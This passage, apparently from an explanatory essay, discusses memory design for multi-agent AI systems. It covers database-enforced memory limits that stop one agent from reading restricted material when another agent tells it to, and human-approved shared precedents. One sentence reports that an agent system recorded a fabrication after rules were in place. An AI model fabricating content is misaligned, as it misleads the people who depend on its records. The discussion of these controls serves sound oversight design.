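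Another approach gives agents different memories according to their jobs. In the document-writing system that Waites describes, one agent checks drafts against the sources, while another judges their quality without seeing those sources. The database enforces these limits, so an agent can't read restricted material even if another agent tells it to. Waites supports the design with case studies of one system, not a controlled comparison. In those cases, the system could store a great deal, but its institutional memory became useful only when a person directed how to use it.

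Governed shared memory puts a person or an agreed procedure in charge of what becomes a precedent. Cuadros and colleagues compare four arrangements without ranking them: saving everything, applying written principles automatically, relying on measurable tests, and requiring human approval. Tests work well when there is something definite to measure, while human approval allows for judgment but is slow and passes on the approver's biases. Their own system had 12 event records, 10 of them approved, and 8 approved principles. It still recorded a fabrication after the rules were in place, which led to a new principle about when agents should abstain.

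A system with 12 records is weak evidence of how human approval would work in a shop with 1,000 requests. But the shop doesn't need to approve 1,000 precedents, because the panel already decides ordinary requests well without a record. The supervisor could approve a single ruling on the clause, with the terms it depends on and a review date, and keep the panel's other verdicts out of later prompts.
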